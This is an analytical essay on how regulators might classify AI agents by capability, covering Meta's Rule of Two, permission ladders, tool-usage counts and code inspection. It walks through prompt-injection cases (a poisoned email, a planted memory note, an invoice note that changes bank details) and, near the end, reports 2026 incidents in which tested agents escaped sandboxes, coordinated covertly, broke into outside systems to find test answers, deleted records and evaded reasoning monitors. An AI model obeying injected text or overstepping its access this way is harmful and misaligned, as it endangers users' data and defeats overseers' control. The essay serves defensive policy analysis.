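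The filters developers have built against such attacks work poorly. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) describes a study in which researchers tried to beat 12 published defences. The developers of most of these had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the researchers, who could keep adjusting their attacks, got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Meta therefore offers its rule as a stopgap until developers can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, found that more of them covered prompt injection and the hijacking of agents' actions than any other class of attack.

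Meta's three properties match the steps of a typical attack. The agent reads malicious text, accesses something valuable, and then sends it out or damages it. Removing any one step should stop the attack.

Willison had already applied this reasoning to data theft. His "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Meta broadened the first condition to include access to sensitive systems and the third to include changing state, so its rule also covers an injected instruction to wipe a database.

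The name comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, which dates from 2019 according to Willison's *Chromium Docs* (2025), lets programmers combine at most two of three features: untrustworthy inputs, high privilege and an unsafe programming language. In an unsafe language, such as C++, a coding mistake can let an attacker corrupt the computer's memory. Chromium had good evidence for choosing these features, since in March 2019 all but about 5 of its 130 publicly listed critical bugs were obviously due to memory corruption. Meta gives no comparable figures for agents.

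Chromium's experience also shows that even a simple rule needs exceptions and definitions. Chrome's security team generally refuses new code that combines all three features, and it gives programmers a list of acceptable alternatives, such as rewriting the code in a safer language or moving it into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with few permissions. But the rule has exceptions for two widely used software components, and the team admits that some older code breaks it. The team also calls high privilege "a relative term". A regulator applying such a rule to thousands of unfamiliar products will need more exceptions and definitions than a group of experts applying it to its own browser.

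### Drawing the line around a combination

Meta's rule requires supervision for only one of the eight possible combinations of its three yes-or-no properties, which makes it more selective than a test such as "can make payments". For example, an agent that pays fixed salaries from a company's own records would need supervision under the payments test but not under the Rule of Two, because no outsider can write anything that it reads. An inbox assistant with no payment tool would need supervision only under the Rule of Two, because a stranger's email could make it leak its owner's correspondence.

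A test that combines several conditions gives firms more ways to avoid it, but avoiding the Rule of Two often reduces risk, which is what the rulemaker wants. A developer who cuts off an agent's access to private data to escape supervision also leaves an attacker with less to steal. By contrast, a shop could avoid a test for whether an agent "executes transactions" by passing the agent's orders to another company's payment software, which may not reduce the risk at all.

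Meta's main example is a hypothetical Email-Bot that summarises new messages, searches old ones for context and sends replies. It has all three properties, so a spam email could instruct it to forward the contents of the inbox to the attacker. Meta suggests three remedies. The developer can remove A by letting the bot read only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. They can remove B by running it without sensitive data, for instance in a test environment, which would make it safe but nearly useless as an email assistant. They can remove C by letting it write only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft.

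In Meta's next example, a public travel assistant searches the web and holds a customer's private details, so it has A and B. Meta limits C by requiring the customer to confirm every reservation or payment. It also bars the assistant from visiting web addresses it has constructed, because an address can carry stolen data to whoever runs the site. A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms has A and C. Its developer keeps it from reaching private data by running the browser in a sandbox without the user's saved logins.

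Meta's last example is a coding agent that can change a company's live systems, which gives it B and C. To keep out untrusted text, the developer filters everything the agent reads by author, and people review material the filter wrongly blocked. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two*, a security blog's commentary on Meta's post, doubts that this would work well because programmers don't cryptographically sign most code changes, which makes authorship hard to prove.

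The line looks less bright in these examples than in the three-item list. The travel assistant still makes bookings after the customer clicks "confirm". Meta describes it as an agent without property C, but one could equally call it an agent with all three properties under human supervision. Both descriptions lead a developer to the same design, but if a law put every agent with all three properties in a strict tier, the description could determine whether the agent needed outside testing.

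Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. The agent might start with web access and no private data, then irreversibly disable communication before opening internal files. An inspector would have to classify the sequence of permissions, because the agent would appear to have all three properties if judged by its list of tools alone.

### Sensitive systems and mixed inboxes

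Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison liked the rule but objected to this label for agents that read untrusted input and can change state, because such agents can do harm even without access to private data. Willison added that making an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" to its user's security. Such an agent might run in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk" in the diagram.

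The reply answers the objection but makes the test less precise. Someone must decide which systems matter, and two inspectors could disagree about a company's public website or its stock list. Ayzenberg's test also concerns outcomes for the agent's user, whereas a regulator would also care about other people, such as strangers who receive thousands of messages from a hijacked agent. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule doesn't address.

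Deciding what counts as untrustworthy is just as hard. The mbgsec commentary asks how Email-Bot is supposed to distinguish spam, which is untrusted, from private emails, which are sensitive. A single message can be both, such as a confidential invoice from an outside supplier. An agent that reads an ordinary inbox therefore has both A and B, so its developer has only C left to remove. Restricting the bot to trusted senders helps, but not if an attacker takes over one of their accounts.

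### Splitting a task across sessions or agents

Meta's limit applies within a session, and an agent may get around it by starting a new one. The new session is safe only if nothing harmful carries over, but many agents keep notes, files or a memory of user preferences between sessions. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note tells an agent to name a company called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries, and the agent saves this as a default. In a later session without the note, the user requests a routine summary and the agent names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of the correct firm.

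In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how often such attacks work. They gave agents built on five language models a malicious request, then ended the session and deleted the conversation but kept the agents' memory and files. They then started a new session with an innocent task. Across 486 test cases in online shopping, travel and finance, 42% of the attacks succeeded on average. Attacks that planted false facts worked 74% of the time, and those that redirected the agent's actions worked 36% of the time. Attempts to alter the agent's preferences rarely worked.

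A regulator could close this gap by treating anything an agent saved after reading untrusted text as untrusted too. But most agents with a long memory would then have property A permanently, so the rule would cover many more of them.

Dividing the work among several agents creates a similar problem. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One reads incoming email and nothing else. Another checks invoices against the firm's records, a third approves payments, and a fourth makes them. A coordinator assigns the work and keeps the bank's list of payees. None of the five has all three properties, so each satisfies the Rule of Two on its own.

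But the agents also pass text to one another, so instructions hidden in an email can travel from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator. Alhindi therefore applies the rule to the whole team, using the network of links between its members. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if any agent is in both sets and can change state or send something out. Four of the five agents meet that condition.

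To see whether this mattered in practice, Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a malicious note attached, which instructed any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank details. The email came from the supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the email account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the bank details 7 times. No money went to the attacker during the test because the approval agent had approved each invoice with the old details before the change, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

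Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small conventional program that extracts each invoice's number, order number, total and supplier. No language model processed the rest of the email. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent and no account changed. This remedy suits invoices, which have a few predictable fields, but it wouldn't help a team summarising customer complaints.

The experiment involved one team of agents, one malicious email and an older, small model, so the rates may not hold elsewhere. Whatever the rates, if a law applied the Rule of Two to individual agents, a firm could split one strictly regulated agent into five lightly regulated ones without reducing the risk. Applying the rule to whole systems would prevent this, but an inspector would need a complete map of what can send text to what. Alhindi had such a map because the team ran on seL4, a small and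 mathematically verified operating-system kernel, in a setup that fixes every permission and link before the system starts. Companies whose agents create other agents as they work have no fixed map to give an inspector.

### One threat, and one regulator's use of the rule

Meta wrote the rule to help developers avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection. It does not cover agents' mistakes, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or excessive privileges, among other dangers. The post includes no duty to register or test an agent and no procedure for disputed cases. The rule also does not depend on the field an agent works in or the people it affects, although Nannini and colleagues argue that both help determine the agent's position under EU law.

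Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, nevertheless included a "Rule of 2" in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), which describes the rule as a simplified way to set a minimum threshold of guarantees that "must never be crossed". Its example is an agent that answers email automatically. The AEPD says such an agent should not be allowed if it accepts messages without any guarantee that they are harmless, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and can act by itself.

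The authority considers three configurations manageable at best. An agent that reads uncontrolled information and can access sensitive data must not act without human supervision. An agent that can access sensitive data and acts automatically needs guarantees that its information is sound and secure. An agent that reads uncontrolled information and acts automatically must have no access to sensitive or personal data.

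The AEPD also settles whether a change to the agent's own memory counts as changing state, a question the mbgsec commentary raised about Meta's version. In the Spanish example, altering long-term memory is an action, just like sending a reply. This reading covers attacks such as the planted expense rule, since an agent that saves what it reads already has property C.

The AEPD presents the rule only as a general minimum focused on cybersecurity and "a good starting point for analysis". Organisations must still consider whether the agent's information is complete, up to date and free of bias, and whether the agent uses more personal data than it needs. European law places further conditions on automated decisions, particularly those that involve children or especially sensitive data. The rule also does not determine whether a firm must carry out a formal data protection impact assessment,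 which depends on what the firm does with the data and on the type of agent.

The Spanish guidance thus sets a bright-line minimum and leaves everything above it to an open assessment of risk. An agent that fails the rule needs to be redesigned or supervised, but one that passes is not presumed lawful. Firms may still be tempted to stop at the minimum because it is the easiest part to check. The law firm Freshfields observes in *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* that businesses may treat the guidance's safeguards, including the "rule of 2", as a compliance checklist.

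### Ranking agents by what they can undo

The Rule of Two treats every change of state alike, so saving a draft counts as much as sending a million euros. A permission ladder separates them by ranking agents according to the most powerful tool they have. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, propose one with five levels for public bodies and other regulated organisations:

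| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work only with the text it receives | Summarises a document that an official pastes in |
| 2 | Use safe local tools with no outside access | Checks a draft form for missing fields in a sandbox |
| 3 | Read outside sources but change nothing | Searches a case-law database |
| 4 | Make outside changes that are cheap to undo | Creates a pending case note |
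| 5 | Make outside changes that are costly to undo | Submits a final filing or makes a payment |

Safin and Balta keep this ranking separate from autonomy. It reflects how hard an action is to undo, which doesn't change when an organisation requires someone to approve it. An agent that makes payments stays at level 5 even if a firm adds an approval button, so the firm can't game the ranking just by having an employee click "yes".

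A firm can move down a level by staging its agent's changes. The agent writes to a draft or pending record, which someone must then finalize, or can discard if it is wrong. Safin and Balta count this as a drop from level 5 to level 4. Staging reduces the risk only if someone checks the draft before finalizing it.

The boundary between levels 4 and 5 also takes judgement, because "costly to undo" is an open standard within a scale that looks technical. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent sorts a public body's incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. They place this at level 4, reasoning that recipients of misdirected items can correct the mistake. That is plausible for routine mail between colleagues, but if the agent sends a medical file to the wrong person, the disclosure can't be undone.

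Level 3 has a different weakness. An agent that can read both the web and a private database seems harmless on the ladder because it changes nothing, but Willison points out that even a request to load an image can carry stolen information to an attacker. The Rule of Two would count that request as external communication and require supervision. This makes it better than the ladder at detecting routes for theft, though it is worse at separating trivial changes from serious ones.

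Both kinds of test assume that an agent with fewer tools is safer. Alhindi measured the effect with AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which researchers hide an attacker's instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent had every available tool and 7% of the time when it had only the tools its task required. With fewer tools, the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks, 58% compared with 68%, although this difference may be due to chance. Alhindi took the list of necessary tools from AgentDojo's solutions, and a company that doesn't know its agent's tasks in advance would have to allow more tools.

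All the attacks that still succeeded used tools that the agent needed for its job. In about half of them, an agent with a tool for paying a bill used it to pay the attacker. A test based on tools can't distinguish that payment from a legitimate one, because the difference is in the recipient. Firms can also restrict recipients, for example by allowing transfers only to an approved list, but a regulator that takes such restrictions into account has to examine how each tool works.

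### The four test agents

The table applies both schemes to the test agents, on the assumption that the shopping agent browses ordinary online shops and the payment agent reads suppliers' invoices.

| Agent | A: untrusted input | B: private data or sensitive systems | C: changes state or communicates | Rule of Two | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Yes | Yes, payment details and address | Yes | Needs supervision | Level 5 |
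| Coding | Depends on what it reads | Yes | Yes | Needs supervision unless the firm filters its input | Usually level 5 |
| Advice-only | Depends on its sources | Yes, patient data | No | Passes | Level 3 |
| Payment | Yes | Yes | Only with approval | Passes on paper | Level 4 or 5 |

Both schemes over-include the shopping agent. It has property A because sellers write the product pages it reads, and Meta's travel example suggests that a person should confirm every purchase. Confirming each order would remove much of the benefit of having an agent buy washing-up liquid. Neither scheme adjusts for the 50-euro cap, though a firm that used the cap to justify a lighter tier would also need to limit total spending.

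Under the Rule of Two, the coding agent's result depends on who wrote the material it reads, which the description "runs code" leaves out. If the agent works only on the company's own files, it may pass. Once it opens a public web page or a customer's bug report, it has all three properties. Its level on the ladder depends instead on where the code runs. The same tool belongs at level 2 in a sealed sandbox and at level 5 if it can make lasting changes to live systems.

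Neither scheme captures the danger of an agent that only gives advice. An agent that looks up patient records changes nothing, so it passes the Rule of Two and lands in the middle of the ladder. If an attacker tampered with its sources, it could give false advice, but Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a "lower consequence" result of prompt injection. That label is wrong for advice about medication, though it may fit restaurant tips.

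The payment agent passes the Rule of Two only if the person approving its transfers provides real supervision. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail because a user blindly confirms a warning. Meta's requirement for "reliable" validation could exclude an employee who never reads the transfers, if an inspector found out. On the ladder, the agent is at level 5 if the employee's click authorises it to send the money, and at level 4 if it only creates a pending transfer that the click makes final. An employee who clicks without reading would approve the same fraudulent transfer in either case.

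## What capability tests would catch among agents in use

The cost example assumed that the capability rule would place 40% of harmless agents in the strict tier. Nobody has a census of agents that could confirm that figure, but researchers published three partial counts in February and March 2026. The researchers counted different things (tools, individual actions and finished products), and the share a test would catch depends heavily on which is counted.

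### 177,000 published tools

The largest count comes from Stein's study for the UK AI Security Institute. It covers tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets any compatible agent use a tool without custom programming. Developers package the tools in small programs called MCP servers. For example, a calendar server might contain one tool for reading appointments and another for creating them.

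Stein found 73,338 candidates by searching GitHub for projects described as MCP servers and adding entries from a directory called Smithery. Stein removed duplicates and projects that no user had starred, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check that each remaining entry was a real server. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

The same model labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning then labelled 100 items each without seeing the model's labels, and theirs matched 81% of the time. That is good enough for statistics, but it would be awkward in law because if a regulator sorted all the tools this way, an expert might dispute about 34,000 of the labels.

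| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (reads data) | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning (analyses it) | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action (changes something outside the agent) | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of monthly downloads over the period, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Most of the growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer.

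Finance is harder to isolate because the category that includes it, "business management, finance, and customer service", also covers online shops and marketing. That category makes up about 18% of the tools but only 4% of downloads. Tools matching business and financial occupations make up 5% of the tools and 1% of downloads.

The download figures are weaker evidence than the tool counts. Stein found them for only 3,854 servers, and they record installations rather than use, so a developer who tries a server once counts as much as a company that runs it all day. Stein also assumed that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. The figures leave out private company tools and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. On one of the two download sites, 13 servers made up 79% of downloads, so mislabeling one of them could noticeably change the result.

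### From tools to agents

A law would classify agents, and an agent needs only one action tool to count as acting. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, but 11,174 of the servers, or 58%, contain at least one. An agent connected to three servers at random would have an action tool 92% of the time. Developers don't choose at random, but the share of agents that can act is almost certainly well above 36%.

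It is easy to confuse tools with agents when counting them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites the Institute's data to argue that regulators should consider an AI system's autonomy, tools and setting. The paper says that half of "downloaded agents" were designed for unconstrained environments such as the open web, but the Institute had counted downloads of tools. Agents can also be counted in more than one way. Matias and Zhang report that Meta's Muse agent system, released in September 2026, quickly reached over four million users. A regulator could treat Muse as one product to test or as millions of agents with different permissions.

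*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, recording 45 facts about each from public sources and correspondence with developers. Twelve were chat applications, five operated a browser or device, and 13 were platforms for automating office work. All 30 would meet a test for agents that change something outside themselves, but the researchers included only products with write access to a computer, so this result doesn't show how common such agents are. The researchers used the ability to act to decide what counted as an agent, which illustrates a difficulty for legislators, since a strict tier defined the same way would cover nearly everything except advice-only systems.

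A "runs code" test may not be much more selective. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined ten open-source applications built with AutoGen, a popular framework for making agents. Eight could run arbitrary code, and the other two had preset tools. The sample was chosen from popular or distinctive applications, many aimed at programmers, so the proportion may be lower among customer-service agents. The overall proportion is probably rising, though. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

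If a test catches almost every agent, a regulator can't use it to identify the ones to worry about. In the cost example, a rule that put all 10,000 agents in the strict tier would miss no hazardous ones but would impose unnecessary duties on 9,500 harmless ones. The total cost would be 200 million euros, compared with 136 million for the original rule and 195 million for the open standard.

If the duties were as light as registration and basic logging, and cost 2,000 euros per agent instead of 20,000, putting every agent in the tier would cost 29 million euros in total, less than either alternative. But then the legislator might as well skip the test and impose the duties on all agents.

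### Payment tools and the ability to pay

"Executes transactions" looks more selective. Stein had a model rate each server's payment functions from 0 to 4:

- 0: no payment function
- 1: shows payment information, such as past invoices
- 2: creates a payment request or link
- 3: makes payments through another company, such as PayPal
- 4: makes payments directly, for example on a blockchain

The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about 8% of all servers in the study. Stein's text describes these servers as able to execute payments, but the chart describes them as having any payment tools, which could include tools that only display invoices. The share with a dedicated tool for moving money may therefore be below 8%.

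The share of agents that could pay for something is probably much higher. One example in Stein's instructions to the model is Desktop Commander, a server that lets an agent run any command on a computer. It gets a 0 because it is "not payment focused", but an agent with that server and a user's bank login could make a transfer. A general-purpose browser agent can also reach the checkout without a payment tool. Staufer and colleagues found that four of their 30 agents, all browser agents, ask the user to confirm high-risk steps such as payments.

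Which agents the law covers would therefore depend heavily on its wording. A test worded "has a payment tool" would catch the shopping agent but miss many agents that can pay through a browser. "Is able to make payments" would catch those too, along with most coding agents that have internet access and the right passwords. The payment agent would score 2 if it only drafts transfers and 3 if it sends them once someone clicks, so its maker could argue for the lower score.

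A transaction test may also catch lower-risk agents and miss higher-risk ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single requests to use a tool) from customers who build on the company's models. Claude scored each call's risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Unsupervised cryptocurrency trading, which a transaction test would catch, averaged 2.2, while retrieving and displaying patients' medical records, which it would miss, averaged 4.4.

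These scores are only rough comparisons, because Anthropic can't tell whether the trades were real or simulated, and Claude had no fixed criteria for each score. Still, the scores suggest that reading something can be riskier than buying something, which is also the problem with the advice-only agent.

### Adding a condition

A legislator could narrow a capability test by adding a condition about the agent's surroundings, its supervision or the consequences of its actions. The available data give a rough idea of the effect:

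| Test | Condition added | Caught without it | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Works in an open environment | 65% of tool downloads | About 43% |
| Runs code | Unrestricted environment | 8 of 10 AutoGen applications | 7 of 10 |
| Runs code in an unrestricted environment | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 AutoGen applications | 5 of 10 |
| Uses any tool | Action is irreversible | All tool calls | 0.8% |
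| Has payment tools | Spends above a set amount | About 8% of servers | Unknown |

The 43% combines two of Stein's figures. Tools for open environments, such as the web or a whole computer, made up 45% of downloads, and 94% of those involved the ability to act. The condition would remove about a third of the action tools, but not necessarily the safest ones. It would exclude a tool that can only transfer money from one company account, or one that can only change prescriptions, because both work in narrow environments.

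An access condition closer to the Rule of Two would apply to agents that can reach private data or sensitive systems. None of the three counts measures this access, which depends on the accounts and passwords a customer gives the agent after installing it. The same database tool could open a recipe collection or a hospital's records.

The AutoGen applications show that a condition can achieve little when a product has many risky features at once. Of the eight that run arbitrary code, only one, a software-development assistant, runs in a protected container that keeps it from directly changing its host machine. That leaves seven, two of which consult the user at least sometimes. There are only ten applications, so reclassifying one changes the result by ten percentage points.

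Requiring irreversibility may narrow the test far more, but the published figures don't show how many agents it would catch. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but this is a share of calls, not agents. If 1,000 agents each made 1,000 calls, that rate would mean 8,000 irreversible calls. The condition would catch only 0.8% of agents if eight of them made all those calls, but it would catch every agent if each made eight.

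The sample also gives extra weight to agents that make many small calls, as coding agents do when they edit files. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can usually undo an edit. An agent that sends one legal notice a day would barely appear in the data, even though each notice might be irreversible.

Exempting supervised agents would have a large effect if a regulator accepted Anthropic's measure of supervision, which found that a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. The company treats this as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, so people may supervise less when there is more to check.

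Supervision varies among users of the same product too. New users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action and should look instead at whether someone can monitor the agent and intervene. The company sells these agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, and its evidence comes mainly from programming, where mistakes are unusually easy to spot. Still, the evidence shows that exempting agents whose users approve each action could place two customers' copies of one product in different tiers.

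A money limit would help the shopping agent most. If the strict tier started at 1,000 euros a month, an agent capped at 50 euros per order could place 20 orders a month before exceeding the limit. Stein recorded whether tools could make payments but not how much agents spent, so the data can't show how many agents would fall below such a limit.

Payment records don't solve this problem. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) explains that agents that buy data a few cents at a time avoid bank cards because a fixed 30-cent fee would nearly cancel out a 31-cent payment. Many instead use x402, a protocol that lets software pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens usually tied to the dollar. A limit of 50 euros per payment would exempt almost all of these purchases, however many an agent made. To enforce a limit on total spending, the regulator would need to know which payments came from the same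 agent.

On a blockchain, an x402 payment looks the same as any other authorised transfer of its kind, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), so counts of such transfers give only an upper bound on x402 payments. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced x402 payments on the Base blockchain and found that interested parties can inflate the number of payments at almost no cost. They could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. The value that they could not prove to be manufactured was about $20.3 million, more than a hundred times as much. The records don't show who controls a payment, so a firm could also stay under a spending limit by dividing its agent's purchases among several accounts.

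### Who would count and check

A regulator could monitor published tools cheaply, as the Institute did in a project with the Bank of England. This gives early warning. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added a calendar tool to their products. But a list of tools doesn't show which firms use them. Stein considers interviews with regulated companies more precise, though they take a lot of work and can lag events by months or years.

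AI developers see much more. But even Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests from its business customers into one agent's session, and it can't see whether a person later reviews the result. If a regulator asked how many of its customers' agents take irreversible actions, Anthropic could only report the number of actions.

Banks and payment companies could check agents' spending. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025) suggests that payment systems could be chokepoints for monitoring and controlling agents. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* states that its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, has asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

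Banks and payment companies could help enforce a transaction test only if they can recognise an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of 30 agents publish stable technical identifiers that a website can verify, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one to sign its web requests cryptographically. Banks could not help enforce a test for running code, because a coding agent can delete a database without using a payment system.

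Firms that make or use agents could declare each agent's tools and limits, and inspectors could check a sample. Voluntary disclosure would not be enough. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. They gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

Declarations also go out of date. The number of published tools rose from about 4,900 to 177,000 in 13 months, and by February 2026 developers were using AI to help write 62% of new servers. Stein warns that counting tools will stop being useful if agents build their own as they need them. An agent could then write a payment tool hours after its firm had truthfully declared that it had none.

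### Inspecting code without running it

An inspector could check a declaration by reading the agent's code. Cihon and colleagues tested this method on the ten AutoGen applications. Three researchers looked for particular settings in the software and scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. For example, an application scored "higher" on actions unless its developer had switched off code execution. Other settings showed whether an application ran in a protected container and whether it consulted its user always, only before finishing, or never.

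The method takes few resources, and the agent can't do damage during the inspection because nobody runs it. The inspection can show which functions a developer has enabled and whether the developer has overridden a safe default. One application, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protected container that AutoGen normally provides.

The three researchers agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. But their agreement was only 0.30 on actions, the attribute that a capability test depends on, compared with 0.65 on whether the application consults a human, which is a measure of autonomy. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other software, which makes it hard to see everything an application can do. The 0.30 may exaggerate the disagreement, since this statistic tends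 to be low when nearly all items belong in the same category, as they did here.

The settings can also be misleading. AutoGen's "always" option asks for human input after every step, but if the developer has supplied an automatic reply, the agent may continue after a delay without a human answer. An inspector who saw only "always" would think the payment agent was better supervised than it was. A protected container stops an agent from directly changing the machine it runs on, but by default the agent can still reach the internet.

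Inspectors would need legal powers to use the method widely, because 23 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues documented are entirely closed-source. Even with the maker's code, inspectors might not know how a customer had set up the agent. For example, HubSpot's Breeze platform requires approval for actions by default, but its business customers can change that setting, and agents that start automatically can run without approval.

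Code inspection could therefore confirm that the coding agent can run programs, but not what those programs could reach. That depends on passwords, network rules and mistakes in the agent's environment, as OpenAI discovered in summer 2026 when models it was testing compromised another AI company's systems. An inspector would have to examine the customer's network or run the agent in a copy of it, which takes far more work than reading a settings file.

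## The 2026 break-ins by agents under test

An agent's settings show what its developer meant it to reach. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had reached far more than intended during cybersecurity tests, which measure how well a model can break into computers. For these tests, the companies had switched off safeguards that normally stop their models from breaking into computers.

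### Sealed environments that leaked

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its test environment as "highly isolated". The agents had no direct internet access and were permitted to connect only to an internal service that supplied software packages. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents on the package service on 12 May, and another got onto the internet on 26 May.

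In July a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. They also took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, that used an unsanctioned channel. About 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of the activity came from an internal prototype model that OpenAI never planned to release.

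The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, and in August the company found a fourth among transcripts its first search had missed. Each time, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. An outside partner had built the tests, and neither company knew about the open connection. In one case Claude attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. According to Mission Local, Meta has since disclosed that its systems also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

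In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It revised that view in September and now thinks the models tended to misread evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. Researchers re-ran parts of the worst incident with stronger hints that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was on the real internet. The model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

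The false description was only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions. An accurate description of an agent's access helps a regulator put the agent in the right tier, even though it doesn't make the agent safe.

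### What each kind of test would have found

A law might put agents in the strict tier if they can run code and reach the internet. If officials went by the declared configuration, all the agents in these break-ins would be in the light tier, even if OpenAI and Anthropic had declared it honestly. Safin and Balta's ladder and Meta's Rule of Two have the same weakness, since both treat a sandboxed agent as less dangerous.

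A test based on what the agents could actually reach would have put them in the strict tier, but someone would have had to verify that access. For Anthropic's tests, this might have taken minutes, since an inspector could have tried to open an outside web page from the test machine. Anthropic agrees that checking every internet path beforehand would have helped.

The same check would have wrongly reassured OpenAI. The company had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. What an agent can reach depends partly on its skill, so a sandbox that contains one model may not contain a more skilled one. To verify isolation properly, an inspector would need a highly capable model to attack the sandbox, and a failed attack would show only that this model failed on that attempt. OpenAI now plans to use its own models to test its barriers continuously.

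An easier option is to count indirect connections, as Alhindi did for teams of agents. OpenAI knew that its package service could download files from the internet, so a test that covered agents connected to any online system would have put these agents in the strict tier. It would probably also cover many harmless coding agents, whose developers let them install software in the same way.

An open risk assessment could easily have failed too. An assessor who believed that the environment was sealed would have had good reason to call the tests low-risk, and Anthropic concedes that an environment with only fictional targets may look low-risk. A model's mistaken belief can also spread to the systems that monitor it. Anthropic tried out new automated monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning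 led them to classify the environment as simulated.

A better assessor might have considered what would happen if the isolation failed. The models were good at hacking, their safeguards were off, and some of their tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

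But people at OpenAI had clearer warnings than an outside assessor would have had, and the tests continued. In late May, one internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff then decided the evaluation could go on. An open standard relies on this kind of case-by-case judgement. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the agents' communication was.

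OpenAI has since limited this discretion. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also requires automated monitoring of the model's reasoning in every tool-using evaluation of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. This requirement applies no matter how secure anyone believes the sandbox is.

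### Errors of the test and errors of fact

A test can misclassify an agent even when everyone has the facts right, as a test based on action does with the advice-only agent. But in Anthropic's four incidents, a test for internet access would have classified the agents correctly if the company had known what access they had, so better wording wouldn't have helped.

| Case | Stated access | Real access | Why a test of declared access goes wrong |
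|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-only agent | Reads data, cannot act | The same | The test measures the wrong thing |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No internet | Open internet | The facts are wrong |
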